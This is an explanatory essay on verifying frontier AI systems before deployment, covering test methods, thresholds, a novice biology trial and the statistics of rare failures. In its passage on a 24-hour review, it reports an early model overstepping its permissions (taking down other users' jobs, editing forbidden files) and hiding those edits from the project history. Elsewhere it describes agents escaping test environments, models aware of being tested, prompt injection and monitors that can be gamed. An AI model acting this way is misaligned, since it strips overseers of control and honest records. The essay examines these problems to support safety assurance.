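# Verifying advanced AI systems before deployment: what would have to be checked, and how long agreed methods might take

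## What does it mean to verify an AI system before deployment?

Verifying an AI system before deployment means establishing that a stated claim about it is true, with evidence that other people can examine, before a developer releases the system or puts it to use. Most proposals for doing this concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes the model's tools and instructions and the filters and monitors around it.

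Suppose a developer says that its model will not help an untrained person break into a hospital network. A hospital, an insurer or a government might want someone to verify that claim before release. What the verifier can find out depends partly on when in the model's history they check.

### From training to release

Developers build a frontier model in stages, starting with pretraining. They run very large amounts of text and other data through a neural network, a web of simple computing units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which are called weights. Engineers don't write the weights by hand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. A verifier therefore cannot tell from the weights what the model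 will do for a would-be intruder.

A check could come even before this stage. *Verification of Frontier AI* (UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2025) describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. This would establish who is training what and at what scale, but it would provide no information about hospitals.

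The next stage, post-training, is further training that turns the raw network into an assistant with the behavior and limits its developer wants. During this stage the developer saves intermediate versions, or snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model) also describes a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Testers value it because it shows what the model can do if someone removes the protections. Testing snapshots gives testers more time, but the snapshots differ from the final product. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, it ran its slowest biological tests, which involved human participants, on an early snapshot, and relied on automated scores to argue that the later version had comparable abilities.

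The company's own staff then start using the model, often weeks before the public hears of it, so a check done only before public release comes too late to prevent harm inside the company. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff could use previous models as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the tests run during training, but Anthropic first held this one back for a 24-hour review because a capable model with access to company systems can do damage there. In the same year, OpenAI paused internal deployment of a new model after a series of incidents and rebuilt its safeguards.

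Before public release, the developer adds the remaining safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. This is the first stage at which a verifier can examine the system that customers will use. Even then, "the model" may refer to more than one system. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Anthropic sells Fable to everyone with extra blocks on biology and hacking, and gives vetted organisations Mythos with some of those blocks relaxed. The hospital claim could therefore be true of only one of them.

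What an AI system can do may also change after release. Developers update models and connect them to new tools, and outsiders discover new ways to get more out of them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lists all of these as reasons to test again.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort in 2023, thinks most checking happens too late in development. Chip factories measure a wafer at each step of production, so engineers learn which step failed while they can still act on it. A test at the end of the line can show that the wafer is bad, but not which step failed. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, judges that frontier AI evaluation is still "largely an end-of-line test". Anthropic's testing of snapshots is a partial exception, though the company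 does the measuring itself.

### Verification, evaluation, validation, audit and certification

People in the field use words such as "evaluation" and "verification" loosely, but the differences affect what we can conclude when a model passes. An evaluation is a measurement. For example, a tester might give the model 200 hacking exercises and report that it solved 60. To verify the hospital claim, the tester would have to establish whether a person with no training could hack into a hospital with the model's help, and solving 60 exercises does not settle that.

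*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" in much this way, to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it more narrowly in its *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, where verification is one type of evaluation, checking a product against the specifications its builders worked to. Two governments could therefore agree to "verification" and have different activities in mind.

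Validation concerns whether the requirement was the right one. Suppose a specification requires a model to refuse 500 listed hacking questions, and a verifier confirms that it does. If real intruders never ask questions like those, and instead have the model work through a break-in one innocent-looking step at a time, the model has met its specification but a hospital they target is no safer. NIST points out that validation, unlike verification against a specification, requires knowledge of the user and the setting. This is a current problem for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-deployment tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

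An audit covers more than any test. Brundage and colleagues define it as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor of the hospital claim might read the test logs, ask the testers whether managers pressed them to finish early, and confirm that the product is running the filter described on paper. Certification is a formal pass from a recognised body, which others can rely on without repeating the work. Before February 2025, AISI judged the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. The field has more tests now, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that the two most demanding of their four levels of audit were not yet feasible.

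### What every check needs

A pass-or-fail check, whatever it is called, needs a claim to test, a method for testing it, a pass mark and someone to judge the result.

The claim has to be specific enough that evidence could disprove it, and the hospital sentence is still too vague. "This model" could mean the bare weights or the whole system with its filters. "Help" could mean any useful hint, or only help that an ordinary search engine would not have given. "Will not" leaves open whether a single success in a million attempts would make the claim false. More precise wording does not always solve the problem, and NIST warns that some requirements cannot be turned into testable criteria.

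Because it would be irresponsible to let volunteers attack a working hospital, a tester could build a replica of its network, recruit people with no security training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and count how many in each group get in. AISI runs comparisons of this kind, which it calls human uplift studies. It also runs cheaper automated tests in which the model itself tries to find a "flag", a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. For claims about inexperienced attackers, AISI advises using test prompts that imitate inexperienced users, for example prompts taken from recorded sessions with such people. It has also found that a model's performance varies greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the rest. Replicas and flag exercises are only proxies, so someone also has to show that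 success on them tracks success against real systems.

The pass mark determines whether a result counts as a pass or a fail. In the replica study, one could require that no more than one participant in a hundred gets in with the model's help, or that the group with the model does no better than the group with the search engine. If the network is so badly defended that a fifth of both groups get in, the model fails by the first mark and passes by the second. This is a good reason to fix the mark before seeing the result, and AISI says it aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. Companies have begun to write down their own marks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares the safety policies of a dozen developers. The common elements include capability thresholds that call for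 new protections, and conditions under which the company would halt deployment. Whether a model has crossed such a threshold can still be a matter of opinion. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

The judge decides whether the evidence meets the required standard, and need not be the person who ran the test. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who works for the company, makes the final decision about risk. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, since a developer pursues speed and market position while also deciding when its own product is too dangerous to release. An outside judge avoids this conflict but often lacks the access needed to assess the risk.

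### Checking one's own system and checking someone else's

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes two kinds of verification. In the first, which computer scientists have long studied, a developer checks whether it has correctly built a system that it fully controls. In the second, someone other than the verifier controls the system and tries to show the verifier that it has certain properties. Trager (2025) argues in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* that the outside verifier faces all the technical challenges that the developer does, plus additional ones.

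For the hospital claim, the developer's own testers can load any snapshot, remove the safeguards and run the replica study as often as the budget allows. An outsider must also ask whether the model being tested is the one customers will get, and whether the company showed every result or only the good ones. The UN board is referring to this outside checking when it defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It adds that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly even for their developers. If a method does not work inside the company, giving outsiders access will not fix it. The board thinks that outsiders could already verify some simpler facts, or could do so soon, such as how much computing power a developer uses and whether it followed a declared testing procedure.

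Trager cares about the second kind because of competition. Developers often face a trade-off between safety and performance, if only because testing can delay a product's release by months. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make models safer at every level of performance. Each developer could keep the gain as extra safety. But a developer that fears its rivals will use the gain to increase performance has a reason to do the same, and the whole field may end up with more powerful systems that are little safer than before. If each developer could verify that the others were holding back, it could hold back too with less fear of falling behind. Trager sketched this argument in a talk of a few minutes, with a diagram and no data, and how much safety developers would actually give up is an open question. The argument does explain why a company might want outsiders to check its rivals and accept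 the same checks itself.

### False passes and false fails

A check can produce a false pass, where a false claim is judged true, or a false fail, where a true claim is judged false. Measurement specialists have long distinguished these two errors. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls the chance of accepting a bad item the "consumer's risk" and the chance of rejecting a good one the "producer's risk".

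The guide also gives a way to trade one error for the other. In one of its examples, waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. A laboratory whose readings can be off by 1 nanogram might accept only samples that read 9 or less. It will then pass fewer samples that exceed the limit but reject more that meet it. The guide describes where to draw the line as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of being wrong. The arithmetic assumes a single measurable quantity with a true value. An AI system's helpfulness to burglars is not such a quantity, but the same trade-off applies.

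The words "consumer" and "producer" fit AI less well, because a false pass on the hospital claim harms the hospital and its patients, who may never have bought or used the model. The developer may lose reputation or face a lawsuit, but that is a fraction of the harm. After a false fail, the developer loses sales and time, and hospitals lose a tool their own staff could use to find and fix holes in their networks. This defensive use is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners when it decided against general release. A developer that judges its own model bears nearly all the loss from a false fail but only part of the loss from a false pass.

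The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is a documented false pass. Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not cause damage inside its systems. Specialists ran about a dozen lines of testing in parallel, including a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Over the following weeks of use, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. One of those versions, asked to stop a single evaluation job, took down all similar jobs for every user. Another edited files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history. Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours. They were rare and tended to appear in long working sessions, which the automated tests imitated badly,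 and testers had focused on the most blatant failures because time was short. The company still believes that the model had no hidden goal of its own, so the review may well have been right on that narrower claim.

### Three different times

Two people can both be right when one says that verifying a model takes two weeks and the other says it will take many years, because they may mean different things by "verifying."

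The shortest of the three is the time to run one check with an existing method. AISI's automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and a written report. Its most intensive work, which involves expert attackers and sometimes studies with human participants, can take several weeks. The replica hospital would belong in this last category.

Developing a method takes longer, and how much longer is hard to predict. Someone has to invent the test and then show that it measures what it should. AISI does this work ahead of time, approving its experiments and even drafting its reports before it receives a model, so a two-week test may follow many months of preparation. For some methods, nobody knows whether the work will succeed. The experts behind the UN board's brief gave estimates for developing computer chips that could prove to a rival state what they had been used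 for. These ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

Finally, rival companies and governments need time to agree on which claim to test, how to test it, what score passes and who judges the result. In March 2025, NIST announced a project to speed up the writing of AI standards, and it took comments on its outline for AI testing until September. NIST must submit the resulting draft to an American committee, which may then propose it to an international committee that works by consensus. NIST intends the draft to be a general framework without detailed instructions on methods, because the methods are changing too fast. Even if both committees agreed on it, companies and governments would still have to decide which test to run on the hospital claim and what score to accept.

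## What would have to be checked?

A bank that lets an AI agent write software and run it on the bank's own computers has more to fear than the hospital, which feared only that a model would help a stranger break in. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.) The agent might move money without being told to, or obey an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in an invoice. Someone might steal the model, or the supplier might replace it without telling the bank. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, an inquiry by Britain's Treasury Committee into AI in finance uncovered significant risks to consumers and to financial stability.

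To trust the agent, the bank would want someone to verify seven claims. The first three are that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that it does not tend to pursue harmful ends unprompted, and that its safeguards hold against determined users. The next two are that people can monitor and stop its actions, and that its weights are secure. The last two are that the developer's account of its own practices is true, and that the version on sale is the one testers examined.

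### Dangerous capabilities

Of the things testers would have to check, capability is the one they know best how to measure. They give a model hard tasks, push it to do its best and compare the results with those of earlier models. When Anthropic tested hacking ability this way, Mythos 5.1 far outperformed the company's Claude Opus 5 on almost every reported test, so nobody could use those results to argue that Mythos 5.1 is harmless in the wrong hands.

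Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower one, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher one, where it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards at the lower threshold and claims that the model lacks the capability only at the higher one.

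The claim that the bank's agent is incapable of causing harm can be ruled out before testing. An agent that can find and repair a flaw in payment software can also find one to exploit, and the bank is paying for that skill. The case for trusting the agent has to rest on how it behaves and on the limits and supervision around it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether beginners with access to models could do physical laboratory work, whereas most biology tests put questions to a model. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

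An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The 76 in the other could use only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

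Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). On that measure, the models made no detectable difference. They may have helped with parts of the work. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those who succeeded with models also did so about six days sooner. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models completed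 the step. Pooling all the results afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The trial's main weakness is that so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. The trial may also understate what a more skilled user could get from the same models, since 40% of the group with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In other ways the trial was easier than a real project, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory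 or combine the steps.

The trial's other limit is its age. Two new models came out while it was running, and the companies had released more by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Seven months later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help such a person. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different models, but a verifier in late 2026 could not use the trial to clear a current model.

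Computer-based tests are faster. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written, multiple-choice and programming tasks. This avoids the cost of a laboratory but leaves out the manual skill that many of the Boston participants struggled with.

### Harmful behaviour that nobody asked for

The bank's agent may be able to empty an account but have no tendency to do so. Testers look for such a tendency by putting a model in simulated situations where it could do harm, recording what it does and sometimes inspecting its internal states. The bank could run a similar test itself in a copy of its systems, by giving the agent a task that gets stuck, leaving a colleague's password in a file, and seeing whether the agent uses it.

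Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Misalignment means aims or habits that conflict with what the developer intended. Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received and its tests of them. It treats each as grounds for thinking hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combines them to reach "very unlikely". That step works only if the four kinds of evidence can fail independently. If models had become good at hiding their aims, the clean record of earlier models and the clean test results of the new ones could both be misleading.

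In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. These ratings are expert judgements, and another expert could read the same evidence differently. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found signs that this had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave little idea of how much it changed the model's behaviour.

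### Safeguards against determined users

Safeguards have to work against people who are trying to get round them. Red-teamers test this by searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The strength of that evidence depends on who searched, for how long and with what skill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits government testers at AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release.

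Developers also measure how often safeguards trigger. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. A bank needs this figure to judge how often false alarms will interrupt its programmers, but the figure does not measure how many attacks get through.

Someone with no account at the bank can also attack the agent. If the agent reads invoices, a fraudster can write instructions into one, an attack called prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects of Anthropic's latest system card. A bank would want the test repeated with its own documents and tools, because an injected instruction does more damage when the agent can make payments.

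Red-teaming is an established practice, but testers have no agreed standard for how hard they must try. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what the field should work on. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second on the resulting list of cost-effective priorities. Several members of the team work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendation.

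### Monitoring and stopping the agent

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or a second model can monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. One way to test such a monitor is to give a model an ordinary task along with a secret harmful one, and count how often the monitor notices. *Monitoring Monitorability* presents a set of tests for how well this monitoring works, and reports that reading a model's reasoning caught more than watching its actions alone. It concludes that frontier models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

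Monitoring a model's chain of thought may not keep working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, warns that changes in how developers train models could make the reasoning less revealing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Rewarding a model for good reasoning steps might make it safer, but it might also teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to the monitor. The Forum recommends more research and developing standards.

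Noticing a harmful action is also different from preventing it. In its Risk Report, Anthropic separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and reviews of code before it goes live. If the bank's agent sends a payment at two in the morning and a monitor flags it at nine, the money may be gone. A verifier could test the blocking measures by having the agent attempt forbidden payments in a copy of the system and seeing whether any go through.

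Blocking measures can fail as well. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely" to be mitigated where the misalignment is known, but only "somewhat likely" where it is both unknown and pervasive.

### Security of the weights

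Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitors, so the two previous claims offer little assurance if the weights are not secure. The usual evidence of security is a description of the company's controls, perhaps with the findings of specialists who tried to break in. Ordinary computer security is a mature field with plenty of auditors, but protecting weights is harder because the likely thieves include governments. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can defend against governments alone.

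The experts consulted for the paper ranked three security measures among their top ten priorities: protocols for auditing the security of AI companies, tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights, and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. These are proposals for work still to be done, and the paper has no measurements of how well any company would withstand an attack.

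A bank that rents its AI agent over the internet never holds the model's weights, so it depends on the provider's security, which it cannot inspect. If the bank uses an open-weight model, theft of the weights is not a concern because anyone can download them. But the bank must then supply the safeguards itself, and thieves can study the same model for as long as they like.

### The developer's account of its own practices

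A developer might tell the bank that it tests every model before staff use it and would halt a release if the results were bad enough. An auditor can verify this only if the promise is specific enough to tell whether the developer has broken it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

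Many of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises to consider a pause can do so briefly and then continue development, and an auditor would have to record that it kept its promise. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores are based on written policies, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score suggests.

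Auditors in other fields know how to compare records with conduct. Auditors of AI companies lack precise commitments to check and the access to check them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on goodwill. A large bank, by contrast, can write the commitments into a contract and refuse to sign without a right to inspect.

### The version on sale

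This claim is easy to get wrong. The versions of Fable and Mythos that Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still share their weights, so a test of Mythos would show what the weights can do, but not how Fable responds to a customer. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic said that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics, so a bank that asked for Fable 5 could receive some of its code from Opus.

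Part of the check is simple in principle. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. A verifier could record the hash of the weights it tested and compare it with the hash of the file on the company's servers. The verifier would still need access to those servers, and the hash would not cover the filters, the instructions or the rules that send some queries elsewhere. Without such a check, customers mostly rely on the company's assurance that the system they use is the one that was tested.

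The bank also changes the system whenever it gives the agent a new tool. It could keep a fixed set of test tasks and rerun them after each change. That would catch a large shift in behaviour, but a small one could be mistaken for the normal variation in a model's answers between runs.

### The seven claims compared

Measurement methods are well developed only for the claim about capability. For several of the other claims, the components of a check exist, but there is no agreement on how to combine them.

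| Claim | Evidence gathered today | What it leaves open | Maturity of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Automated tests, work by expert attackers, trials with novices | Whether results carry over to real harm; whether testers got the model's best performance | The most developed, but human trials are slow and date quickly |
| It does not tend to pursue harmful ends unprompted | Simulated situations, inspection of internal states, records of incidents | Rare failures; behaviour when the model does not suspect a test | Early; ratings rest on expert judgement |
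| Its safeguards hold against determined users | Red-teaming by companies and governments | Attacks that nobody has tried | Established practice with no agreed level of effort |
| People can monitor its actions and stop them | Tests of monitors on planted misbehaviour; sandboxes and reviews | Misbehaviour the monitor misses; harm done before anyone reacts | Blocking uses familiar engineering; reading a model's reasoning is new and may not last |
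| Its weights are secure | Descriptions of security controls, attempted break-ins | Theft by a government or an insider | Mature for ordinary threats, immature for the most capable thieves |
| The developer's account of its practices is true | Published policies, system cards and risk reports | Whether staff do what the documents describe | Auditing is mature elsewhere, but AI companies make few precise promises |
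| The version tested is the version released | The developer's statement | Changes to weights, filters or routing | Simple in principle for weights, harder for the whole system |

### Why the pass mark is a separate problem

Even if Hong and colleagues had run a trial large enough to leave no doubt that a model made novices exactly 1.4 times as likely to succeed, nobody could tell from that number alone whether the developer should release the model. The decision also depends on how many people would try, how much harm a success would do, and how much of that harm society would accept in return for the model's benefits.

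In established risk management, people decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse any. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a key step and warns that safety practices for frontier AI do not fully match established processes. All twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining a tolerable level of risk. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for help with biological weapons, correctly identifies the concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

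Companies also set different thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add "expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, though it still runs cyber tests. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies agreed on the test results.

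Anterola and colleagues propose translating such thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each way someone might do harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm from a success (h). They calculate this with and without the AI system and take the difference.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into banks, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million a year. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases the model, using a multiplier that is below one if only vetted customers can use it and can exceed one if anybody can download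 it.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. One estimate used in the calculation puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figures for success rates and release conditions are illustrative and meant to be replaced when better data exist. For biology, the evidence was judged too thin to support any number.

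Even with a good estimate, evaluators need a threshold to compare it with. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The property damage must come from a single incident, so a model that helped thieves take $1 million from each of 2,000 banks in separate thefts would cause $2 billion in losses without any one theft coming near the threshold.

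Someone must also have the authority to decide which risks society should accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that this authority must ultimately rest with government, accountable to Parliament. The first of the ten gaps it found in British arrangements is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk. The government also lacks the power to demand access to models and to restrict or halt their deployment. Developers don't have to submit to independent verification, produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents. The committee wants stronger controls on internal use, training and containment, and stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed. The last two gaps concern liability and redress, and protection for whistleblowers. Without the missing definitions, officials with the power to test a model and halt its release would still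 have no agreed basis for deciding when to halt it.

### Tolerable risk and forbidden behaviour

A pass mark can either set a tolerable level of risk, accepting that some harm will happen below it, or forbid particular behaviours outright. Lawmakers have used both approaches. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which bans some categories of AI system as an unacceptable risk, with California's measurable thresholds for catastrophe.

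The bank would need both. Its human programmers already write faulty code, so it could tolerate some faults from the agent, perhaps as long as the agent's code causes no more outages than theirs. It would not want to tolerate even one case of the agent switching off the log that records its actions. A single violation would show that the agent has broken this ban, but no number of clean tests can show that it never will. In practice, a verifier relying on tests has to choose a tolerable rate of violations even for the ban, then work out statistically how many clean tests would be enough evidence that the agent stays below it.

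Developers write down many such rules in model specifications, documents that describe how they intend their models to behave. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report that companies around the world have begun to publish specifications, but that little independent guidance exists on how to write them. They propose a taxonomy and advice for developers, and identify eight open problems. A specification gives a verifier something more definite to test against than "safe" or "responsible", but it may still be hard to test. In its specification, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". The request is clear, but to check it a tester would have to know how Claude behaves when it thinks it isn't being observed.

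A general specification won't contain the bank's own rules, such as a requirement that two employees approve any large payment. The bank could add that rule to the agent's instructions and hope the agent follows it. It could also withhold the credentials the agent would need to make the payment alone. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked frameworks for such permissions third in importance among their priorities. If the bank enforces a rule this way, the verifier can examine the access settings, which engineers wrote and can read, and has less need to predict what the model will do.

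## How many tests would show that a serious failure is rare?

The bank has forbidden its agent to switch off the log that records its actions. A tester gives the agent 3,000 tasks in a copy of the bank's systems, and the agent never switches off the log. The bank can then conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the agent breaks the rule less than about once in 1,000 tasks, but not that it does so less than once in 10,000.

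Let p be the chance that the agent switches off the log during any one task. If the tasks are independent and representative of real work, the chance of n tasks without a violation is (1 − p)^n. The tester finds the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and rules out anything higher. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is roughly 3/n for more than a few dozen tests, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

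*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

The table shows how many clean tests each bound requires, and how many failures could still happen if the true rate were at the bound. It assumes that the bank's agent does 10,000 tasks a day and that a very popular model receives 2 billion prompts a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites the latter figure for ChatGPT.

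| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures at the bank | Failures at 2 billion prompts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 a day | 2 million a day |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | One every 100 days | 2,000 a day |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | One every 274 years | 2 a day |

To show that a system will average less than one failure over a given number of uses, a tester needs to run about three times that many tests without a failure. For the popular model's first day of use, that means about 6 billion tests.

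If each test takes a minute and the tester runs 1,000 copies of the agent at once, 3 million tests take 50 hours and 3 billion take nearly six years. Something also has to judge every result. If an automated grader misses half of the violations, the tester needs twice as many tests. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 tests, people will have to investigate 300 false alarms in a run of 3 million.

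Existing test sets are much smaller than this. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers two models, one of which fails half as often as the other, and calculates how well a clean result (no failures) on a set that size can distinguish them. The better model is about 14 times as likely to get a clean result if the worse one fails once in 100 requests, but only 1.3 times as likely if the worse one fails once in 1,000, which makes the result almost no evidence. Kaur therefore defends such tests for common failures and thinks developers need other kinds of evidence for rare ones.

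### Aircraft software and driverless cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be about 114 years.

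*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why regulators might want a target as strict as one failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system handles only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could in theory reach the same standard in 16 days. An AI system that a bank uses once a month to close its accounts might come close to this case, but a chatbot that receives billions of prompts a day does not.

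Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same formula, if the bank's agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a violation, it has only about a 23% chance of completing its first 10,000 real tasks without one.

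*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same kind of arithmetic to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the fleet could show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months.

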